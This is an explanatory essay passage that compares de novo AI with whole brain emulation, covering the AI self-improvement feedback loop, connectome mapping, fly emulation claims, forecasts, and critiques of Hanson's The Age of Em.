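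The return to research is the same quantity as *r*. If progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of ability, so efficiency has roughly tripled annually. The number of staff and the number of chips available for experiments have each grown about as fast, which puts *r* at about one, the boundary value.

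But the simple equation assumes that software twice as good does research twice as fast. In practice people still do much of the research, so the feedback loop has more steps, and each can weaken it. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. With *r* at one, those seven points would have to triple research effort, with each point adding about 15%, or the next tripling of efficiency would take longer than the last.

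The actual gain seems to be smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive by the end of that period, compared with little or no clear benefit at the start. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of three. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

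The result depends heavily on *r*. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and each point would need to add only about 7%, which is less than the 9% gain. If AI had merely doubled productivity, as respondents at the upper end of a METR survey of technical workers reported, the gain would be about 4% per point and the loop would fall short on either estimate.

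An average over 16 points may also understate the effect of the latest ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note about the work for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests of ability cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Better data would have to come from the companies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

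Eight times as much code does not mean that research goes eight times as fast. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, research would go only a third faster, because the other three quarters would take as long as before. If AI did 90% of it instantly, research would go ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey behind that conclusion showed little, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

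Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, highlighted an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, mostly after July. OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful, but the chart does not measure how much they speed up its research. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 made only small contributions when they started from an already fast version of the training program.

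Even a self-improvement loop strong enough to sustain itself could stall. Suppose that training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and further progress would depend on improving the other part. Some kinds of software also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for these reasons, which is close to the pattern of jumps and bottlenecks that Yudkowsky predicted in 1998.

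Hardware could be the tightest limit on self-improvement. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, so if AI researchers suddenly became abundant, they might have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Evidence also suggests that many past software improvements work best at large scale. If so, better software would bring smaller and smaller gains once developers stopped adding computing power. But developers may have found improvements of this kind because they expected to have more computers, and might otherwise have found different ones.

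An explosion would be hard to predict. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. One reason, according to the reproduction-number model, is that a system can pass the threshold for self-amplification before its progress visibly speeds up.

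An acceleration in AI built from scratch might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI becomes extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, but remains mediocre at much of the work people pay for. AI research would then speed up greatly with little effect on economic output. Ems, by contrast, would have the full range of human abilities from the start, so they could transform the economy by doing ordinary jobs, even if every attempt to improve on the human brain failed.

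## How close each path is: laboratory results and forecasts

Ems with the full range of human abilities are still hypothetical, since nobody has yet emulated even a worm convincingly. AI built from scratch already does paid work, though its abilities are uneven. To compare the two paths, a forecaster has to assess emulation's progress in scanning, cell modelling and computing separately.

### The 2008 roadmap

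Much discussion of emulation still starts from a workshop held in Oxford in May 2007, whose results Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They listed eleven levels of detail at which engineers might model a brain, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. A finer model requires less insight into how the brain works, because the behaviour should emerge from the parts, but far more computing power.

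In an informal poll, most participants thought emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two hoped a coarser model would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, fast hardware trend | Earliest year, slow hardware trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
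| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also the voltages and ion currents in each part of a cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Each year is when a million dollars would buy a computer that can emulate one human brain in real time. The fast trend is based on supercomputer prices, and the slow trend on the prices of ordinary machines. A project with a billion dollars could start 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

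These dates are lower limits, because they hold only if the scans and cell models are ready by the time the computers are. In 2008 that seemed reasonable. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a shortage of computing power, or of money for scanning facilities, would be the main limit on large emulations, and they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Eighteen years later, computers can easily handle an invertebrate brain, but researchers still don't have a faithful emulation of one, so the roadmap was too optimistic about the biology.

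### Scanning

To map a brain, researchers preserve it chemically, embed it in resin and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has mistakenly joined two cells or lost a branch. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

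The record of mapped nervous systems has grown a great deal, most recently with a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes this map as the largest so far by number of neurons. The other figures here come from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and from *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", 2026), published in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

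| Map | Neurons | Synapses | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 | The whole nervous system |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million | The whole brain, without the nerve cord |
| Male fruit fly, 2026 | over 166,000 | 125 million | The brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | A cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |

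The mouse sample has fewer neurons than the male fly but four times as many synapses. Its map is much less complete. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 of its neurons.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 520,000 times as many as the male fly map. The largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, is around a millionth of a brain. It contains some 16,000 neurons, and researchers fully proofread 104 of them.

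Between 1986 and 2026 the record number of mapped neurons doubled about every four and a half years. A human brain is another nineteen doublings away, which would take more than eighty years at that pace. This projection is crude because the record has moved in a few large jumps, and a complete mouse brain would be another. But mapping would have to speed up considerably to produce a human connectome within a few decades.

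Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping each neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of their findings, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total under $100 billion.

Proofreading accounts for most of the expense. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recalls a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which estimated that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread, and that the work would take up to 17 years. The essay argues that three inventions have since cut this to about $100 million and five years:

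- Researchers can soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, so that they can use light microscopes, which are cheaper and faster than electron microscopes.
- Protein "barcodes" make each neuron glow in its own combination of colours, so software can match up the pieces of a broken fibre.
- Google's tracing program, PATHFINDER, makes far fewer errors than earlier software.

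Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain, so the $100 million estimate is untested. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the barcoding method remains unproven at large scale. They also calculate that imaging a mouse brain in five years with today's electron microscopes would take 40 or 50 large ones. A human brain has around 2,400 times the volume, so the same schedule would take something like 100,000 microscopes. Unless scanning becomes much more efficient, the first human scan will be a huge industrial project that outsiders would see coming years ahead.

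### From a wiring map to a working model

A connectome is like a radio's wiring diagram without the component values. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, it records which cells touch and how many times, but not how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or what happens when the brain releases a chemical such as octopamine. Electron microscopes also reveal very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a cell responds.

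Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet learn or find its way by smell and temperature as a real one does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on a living worm's neurons with light and measured how the signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring diagram, partly because some chemical messages travel outside the synapses.

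The direct remedy is to record what every neuron does and adjust the model until it matches. But the most complete single-cell recording of any animal captured about 80% of its neurons at once, in zebrafish larvae. In the worm, the best is half. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and light scatters too much in brain tissue for microscopes to resolve individual cells more than a millimetre or so below the surface. In people, surgeons have recorded around a hundred neurons at once with a single high-density probe.

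Better instruments will improve these numbers, but Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain this way in the foreseeable future. Researchers would instead have to predict each cell's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. They hope to learn the rules for this in worms, flies and fish, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to mice and people. Google has already released a preliminary dataset that combines the two for a single zebrafish larva. The path to ems depends on whether rules learned in a fish will hold in a human cortex, which is still an open question.

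Simulations of the fly brain have got surprisingly far with a simple model. In 2024 a group including Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, published a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons from the female fly's brain. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, leaks some of the charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same threshold and time constants. The strength of a connection depends only on the number of synapses and on whether another program has classed the sending cell as excitatory or inhibitory.

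The group tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then tested 164 of the model's predictions against experiments on living flies, mostly on feeding and on grooming the antennae, and 91% were right.

This is good evidence that wiring alone explains a lot about some simple reflexes, but we can infer much less from it about everything else a fly does. The model has no learning or hormones, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success start with producing basic brain states such as sleep and waking, then move to reproducing the full behaviour of a species, and finally one recognisable individual. The fly model seems to fall short of the first.

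Hanson's scenario requires emulations that reproduce the particular individual who was scanned. Researchers could in principle test this in flies, because even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they prefer to turn left or right. They could scan a left-turning fly and check whether its emulation also turns left. Employers who copy a skilled engineer would need her emulation to reproduce everything she has learned just as faithfully.

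**Mammals.** The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in a rat's cortex, but its software inferred the connections from the shapes and positions of cells instead of copying them from a particular rat. Another group trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from a mouse's visual cortex, and it learned to predict how real neurons would respond to new films.

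That network is useful, but it is a simulation, not an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues define the terms. A simulation only has to reproduce what a brain does, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or know that it did not. An AI that imitates a person well enough to fool her colleagues would therefore not be an em, although an employer might not care about the difference.

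### The uploaded fly of 2026

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual insect that walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell and extends its proboscis to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon connected a model of about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a fly's body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal".

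The brain in the video was the 2024 model, with all its simplifications. Eon gave it a body, which Shiu's group had not done. But the female brain map does not include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so Eon's engineers had to supply the step from brain signals to leg movements. They had not released the code for that step, which made it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from what the engineers added.

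Other people interested in emulation objected quickly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* discussed what uploading an animal would involve. The non-profit Carboncopies complained that viral posts bypass scientific scrutiny and called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Carboncopies promotes brain emulation, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

More virtual flies followed in September, when programmers used the new male map to make a fly play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code he could find and wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind the Beat Saber fly said that the fly had overlearned one song and did not work on others.

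Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder. It would first need a complete map of a mouse's brain, but researchers have mapped only 0.2% of one at the necessary resolution, and even the optimistic schedule for a complete map is five years.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a more careful forecast, suggesting that faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. If nobody can emulate a fly by the late 2030s despite serious funding, human emulation this century will look much less likely.

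### Computing

Computers were the main worry in 2008 but are now probably the least of the three. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is within reach of one modern AI chip. It would also take one or two terabytes of memory, several times more than such a chip has. If a human neuron needs about as much computation and memory as a mouse neuron, simulating a human brain would take up to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and the memory of between 4,500 and 9,000 chips. Large AI data centres already have far more than that, although passing signals between so many chips could slow the em down.

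These figures apply only if simple models of neurons are good enough. Modeling the voltages and currents inside each cell would multiply the computing power needed by 10,000, and modeling the chemistry would multiply it by another 1,000, according to the roadmap's estimates. AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates for the whole brain ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. The range is wide mostly because of disagreement about which biological details matter, which better hardware cannot resolve.

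*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies the quantity and quality of experimental data as the main barrier. This means that, of Hanson's three ingredients, computers are unlikely to arrive last, so the sudden transition he expected if cell models came last is a real possibility. Even then there should be some warning, because a working mouse emulation would presumably come before a human one, and somebody would still have to scan a human brain.

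### Measures of progress in AI

Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". AI researchers have since built many measures of progress, but Zanichelli and colleagues complain that brain emulation still has no standard way to evaluate a model.

METR's time horizon, one of the easiest measures to interpret, is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. Most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).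 In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that the test tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

The horizon has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, but about every three or four months since 2024. If it doubled every four months from its February 2026 level of 12 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, around the middle of 2028, or in 2030 if it doubled every seven months.

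These dates do not show when AI will reach human level. An AI that fails half of its tasks is not much use without someone to check its work. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that a computer can usually score, while many jobs depend on persuading people, handling objects or working out what the goal should be.

Epoch's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The index can keep rising after models master any one test, but no score corresponds to human-level ability, so the index shows that AI is improving quickly but not how far it is from human level.

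Researchers working on emulation know the size of a human brain, so they can say how much scanning remains, but they cannot yet measure how close any model is to behaving like the brain it came from. The best models so far reproduce a few reflexes of a fly, while AI systems already do useful work and are getting better every few months.

### Which path people expect first

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that uploads could come first if AI software proved very hard to write while scanning was feasible. This condition is still useful because both parts can be checked. AI software has been easier to create than he feared, at least so far, because developers now train it on data instead of writing out rules for thinking. Scanning is feasible for fly brains. For uploads to come first now, AI progress would have to stall for decades while brain mapping sped up.

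Hanson's 2004 estimate of about fifty years for emulation could still be right, but the centuries he thought AI might need look much too long. In 2016 he allowed a hundred years for ems, which leaves plenty of time for AI to arrive first. These forecasts, like Vinge's 1998 ranking, which left out uploading, are the judgements of individuals who had thought hard about the subject. They are about as reliable as the reasons behind them, and one of Hanson's main reasons is now out of date.

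Surveys collect more opinions, though not necessarily better ones. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts which kinds of research would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. About 29% of the 170 respondents chose whole brain emulation, compared with 48% for cognitive science and 40% for artificial neural networks. The groups differed sharply on emulation, which 46% of respondents who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence chose, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

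So the answer depended on who was asked. The question was also about which research would help, not which machine would arrive first, and someone might choose emulation because studying brains could inspire better AI. An earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom has a further weakness, since it covered only 35 people at a 2011 Oxford conference who were already interested in the subject. Both surveys came before the rise of large language models, so they are now mainly useful as history.

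Recent forecasts mostly put human brain emulation "a few decades" away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* uses that phrase, and an Asimov Press essayist thinks today's readers could plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because that essayist and one of the institute's scientists both helped write the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so the forecasts come from the same small group. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. These people know the technical problems best, but they also chose the field, probably because they thought it could succeed.

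Sandberg has tried a more systematic approach, a Monte Carlo simulation that draws random values for each uncertain quantity, works out when emulation would arrive, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates. In his model, emulation arrives only once every requirement is met, which people guessing a single date can easily overlook. Suppose that scans, cell models and computers each have an even chance of being ready by 2060. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready by then is only one in eight. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance could be as high as one in two. The results are only as good as the assumptions, and the hardest one to estimate is how much biological detail an emulation needs.

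The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI, along with "superforecasters" who have done unusually well at predicting other events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) demandingly, as a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' overall odds of AGI by 2050 are nearer 40% than 50%.

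The date of 2050 is not clearly earlier than "a few decades", but the two forecasts set very different standards. A single em of an ordinary office worker would count as a successful emulation but fall far short of the institute's definition of AGI. AI could replace that office worker years before it surpassed the best surgeons and novelists at the non-physical parts of their work. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two.

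De novo AI will very probably be able to do most human work before anyone emulates a human brain. The different kinds of evidence mostly support this order, though they differ on the dates. The best evidence is what laboratories have achieved so far, and the surveys add little to it. Someone who expects ems first would need a specific reason to think AI will stall, such as a long international ban or some ability that training cannot produce.

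### Whether AI could bring emulation sooner

AI already does much of the work of brain mapping. In 2018, a person needed about 11 hours to trace one fly neuron. By the time a female fly's brain had been completely mapped, software did most of the tracing and people spent about 19 minutes on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would take about 14 million person-years, so a human connectome is out of reach unless software also takes over nearly all of the checking. Januszewski and Jain report that adding artificial neurons to the training data made Google's system faster and more accurate.

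AI may help with the cell models too. One group built a network from the wiring of a fly's visual system and used machine learning to estimate the unknown connection strengths, training the network to detect motion. The trained model reproduced the direction preferences that biologists had measured in real cells. This method can compensate for some of the missing data if researchers know what each circuit is for. In much of the human brain they don't, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour.

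Other steps would be harder to speed up. If proofreading became free, mapping a mouse brain would cost perhaps a twentieth of the Wellcome estimate or less, but microscopes would still need years to photograph it, and researchers would still have to keep animals alive while recording their neurons. More capable AI could design better microscopes and run more experiments at once. Chemically preserved tissue keeps for as long as necessary, so scanning could go much faster with enough machines. A forecaster who expects AI to transform research in the 2030s should expect ems sooner too, though the shift should be smaller than if tracing were the only bottleneck.

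Some people hope that emulation could arrive in time to make the AI transition safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the idea that ems could multiply the thinking of trusted humans during a critical period, and asks when emulation might arrive relative to superintelligence. The Asimov Press essayist first took up the subject in the hope that AI modelled on human brains would share human values, but has become less sure because AI is advancing so fast. If AI has to become very powerful before it can speed up emulation enough, ems would arrive too late to help with the first and perhaps most dangerous stage of the transition.

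Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful for neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from brains without copying a particular person's brain. Learning how a cortical circuit works takes much less data than emulating a person, so a programme meant to create ems might produce better AI first.

Both paths could therefore succeed, one after the other. But Hanson's scenario requires ems to come first. If AI helps to create the first ems, it will probably already be doing most human jobs, so employers would have less reason to make a million copies of a good engineer.

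## How much can be predicted about the world after the transition

If human-level AI is built before brain emulations, the world that Hanson's *The Age of Em* forecasts will never exist. Some of its forecasts might still apply to a world run by AI, but only if people can predict anything about a world run by machine minds, which Vinge doubted.

### Vinge's wall and Hanson's fog

Vinge described the singularity as "an opaque wall across the future" because people cannot model minds far more intelligent than their own. He thought we would understand posthumans no better than a goldfish understands its owner. He suggested that such minds might exchange thoughts over connections far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their own self-awareness. Good and evil might stop making sense among them, because those ideas assume separate minds that communicate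 through narrow channels.

Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison in the 1998 discussion. He doubted that minds can be ranked in levels, with none able to understand those a few levels above it. Goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly, but people can. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between systems that can express almost any claim and systems that can't, and once a mind is above that line, others can explain things to it. Hanson pointed out that even rather stupid computer programs could take in most things that people were willing to spell out in enough detail. When a subject is too complicated for one person, a group can often manage it. He therefore thought that prediction gets gradually harder the further ahead one looks, but never hits an absolute limit. He also thought the word "unknowable" did practical harm, because Vinge's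 fans used it to scold anyone who tried to look further.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still had the intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view", close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He imagined a creature whose conscious part is no cleverer than a person, but in which a vast number of unconscious processes sort through information and send suggestions to the conscious part. It would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and thought that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a slow transition.

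Hanson's argument gives us more reason to think we could understand such minds than to think we could predict them. Someone who knows the rules of chess can follow a grandmaster's explanation of her game and predict that she will beat a beginner, but can't predict her moves. Similarly, we might expect a superhuman mind to get what it wants without our knowing how it will do so, and if we didn't know what it wanted, we could predict very little.

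This matters much less for ems, because their minds are no better than ours. Vinge's list of oddities includes copying and merging minds. Ems can be copied, but Hanson treats merging only as a variation on his main scenario.

### Hanson's method

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson works out what would follow from a single technology, brain emulation. He assumes that engineers can emulate brains cheaply, copy the emulations, or ems, and run them at different speeds. He also assumes that brains remain too complicated to reorganise, so an em keeps the habits and temperament of the person it came from, apart from small changes he calls tweaks. He then applies what economists, physicists or psychologists already broadly agree on to one area of life after another, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation. He chooses the outcome that seems clearly most likely, or the simplest to analyse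 when several seem about equally likely.

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan that people could do the same for any disruptive technology and use betting markets to estimate how likely each one is. He thinks any scenario with at least a 1% chance of happening deserves its own book.

Hanson can apply findings about people to machines because he assumes that minds stay almost unaltered. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), quotes an example about rest. Studies suggest that mental fatigue lowers a worker's performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it by about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6%, and six minutes of rest restores it. Hanson concludes that ems will spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks, and that employers will design many tasks to last about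 an hour. These conclusions would not follow if engineers could edit out fatigue. Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, reviewed the book and thought its most uncertain assumptions were those about human-level intelligence being hard to understand.

The scenario also depends on AI progressing slowly. Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI within about fifty years. For emulation, Hanson relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, did not ask a single neuroscientist.

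### From assumptions to forecasts

Hanson expects competition to push wages close to subsistence. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and legal work pays $50. Anyone who can copy a good lawyer can make money by running another copy and charging $49. Competitors do the same, and the price keeps falling until it barely covers hardware, utilities and training. One lawyer could refuse to let anybody copy her for so little, but this only helps her if every equally good lawyer refuses too. The forecast therefore depends on how many people compete. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of running an em by the time engineers have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful tweaks.

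Most of what he forecasts about working life follows from this. Ems who can barely pay for their hardware work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. Many are "spurs", copies that an employer makes at the start of a working day and ends or retires at the end of it, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Although ems are poor, pleasant virtual surroundings are cheap, and they need never be hungry or ill.

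Today the second-best surgeon has plenty of patients because the best one can't treat everybody. If employers could copy the best surgeon, her copies could treat everybody. Most work would therefore go to copies of a small number of people. All the copies of one person are called a clan. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* says most work would go to copies of the best few hundred humans, while Hanson's summary of his book says most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that some clans could have billions or even trillions of members.

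So far the argument has relied only on cheap copying and differences in ability. Hanson adds a psychological claim, that members of a clan should trust each other more than identical twins do because they share memories and a way of thinking. This trust makes the clan a natural unit for borrowing money, bearing legal liability, bargaining over wages and voting. A clan can also advise its members from experience. An em deciding whether to take a job, or whom to marry, can look up how the same decision turned out for thousands of copies of himself.

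Hanson also predicts what kind of people ems would be. Productive workers today tend to be conscientious and agreeable, and they are more likely than others to be married, be religious and get up early, so he expects the same of ems. This inference is weak because ems would descend from a few hundred people out of eight billion, and tendencies among ordinary workers may not hold for such an extreme group.

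Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Employers can then buy as much speed as a job needs. Managers run fast because a fast manager can coordinate more people, while retired ems run slowly to save money. In Alexander's example, running an em at human speed costs $100 a year. An em with $10 in savings can slow down a thousandfold, which reduces the cost to ten cents a year, and live on 1% interest forever. It would experience about one week every twenty years, and would be at risk from any war that broke out in the meantime.

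Hanson expects a typical speed of about a thousand times human, and two calculations help to explain why. The first is about distance. If a person takes a tenth of a second to react, an em running a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can go 15 kilometres and back before the em notices a delay. That distance matches Hanson's limit for comfortable virtual meetings and is about the size of a city, so much faster ems could not talk normally with colleagues across town.

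The other calculation concerns careers in an economy that doubles every month, where skills go out of date quickly. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences 83 years in a month, so it can finish a career before its job changes much. An em at a hundred times human speed experiences only eight years in that time.

This second calculation assumes that the economy doubles every month, which the growth models don't support. If it took 18 months to double, ems would need to run at only about 55 times human speed to experience 83 years per doubling. At that speed they could talk comfortably across about 270 kilometres, so they would have less reason to crowd into a few very dense cities. Doubt about the doubling time therefore extends to several forecasts that seem unrelated to it, including how dense cities would be.

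### The odds, and the trouble with detail

Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* quotes a passage in which Hanson puts the chance that the future will match his scenario in every detail at much less than one in a thousand. Hanson still expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition.

If the analysis were worthless whenever its assumptions failed, these figures would imply that the assumptions had about a one in three chance of holding. That now looks far too high, because AI is far ahead of emulation. If the chance were one in twenty, the overall figure would fall from 10% to 1.5%. So Hanson's 10% is reasonable only if a good part of the analysis also applies to AI. His estimate would also be hard to check, since people could argue indefinitely about whether a forecast had "usefully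 informed" anything.

Sandberg raises a well-known problem with scenarios, the conjunction fallacy. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. If a story has twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. Scenario planners usually deal with this by writing several stories that cover a range of outcomes. Hanson writes one and intends it as the centre of a cluster of similar futures. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would radically change the outcome.

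Past forecasts are not very encouraging either. Hanson cites the engineer John Watkins's 1900 predictions about life a century later as a success, but Alexander judged only eight of the 28 even somewhat correct. Watkins predicted cameras that could send pictures across the world, but also strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander thinks Watkins removed the letters because they seemed inefficient, and that Hanson risks the same mistake by assuming that competition will lead ems to the best institutions. For instance, ems in the book make wide use of prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades.

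### Would ems stay human?

The assumption that ems remain recognisably human seems most likely to fail Sandberg's test. Alexander thinks employers would alter ems until they were no longer recognisably human. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks employers wouldn't need to alter them, because they could copy people who were already suitable.

In a review for Econlib, Caplan wrote that the reasoning in Hanson's book is not "very rigorous". Hanson argues that ems will behave as humans do because they are copies of humans, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of people. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, Hanson's forecasts about friendship, clans and identity would be mostly wrong.

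Caplan also expects ems to be slaves. He argued in Econlib (2016) that, moral and legal barriers aside, employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker could do. With ems, an employer could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death threats, then punish every other copy that did less.

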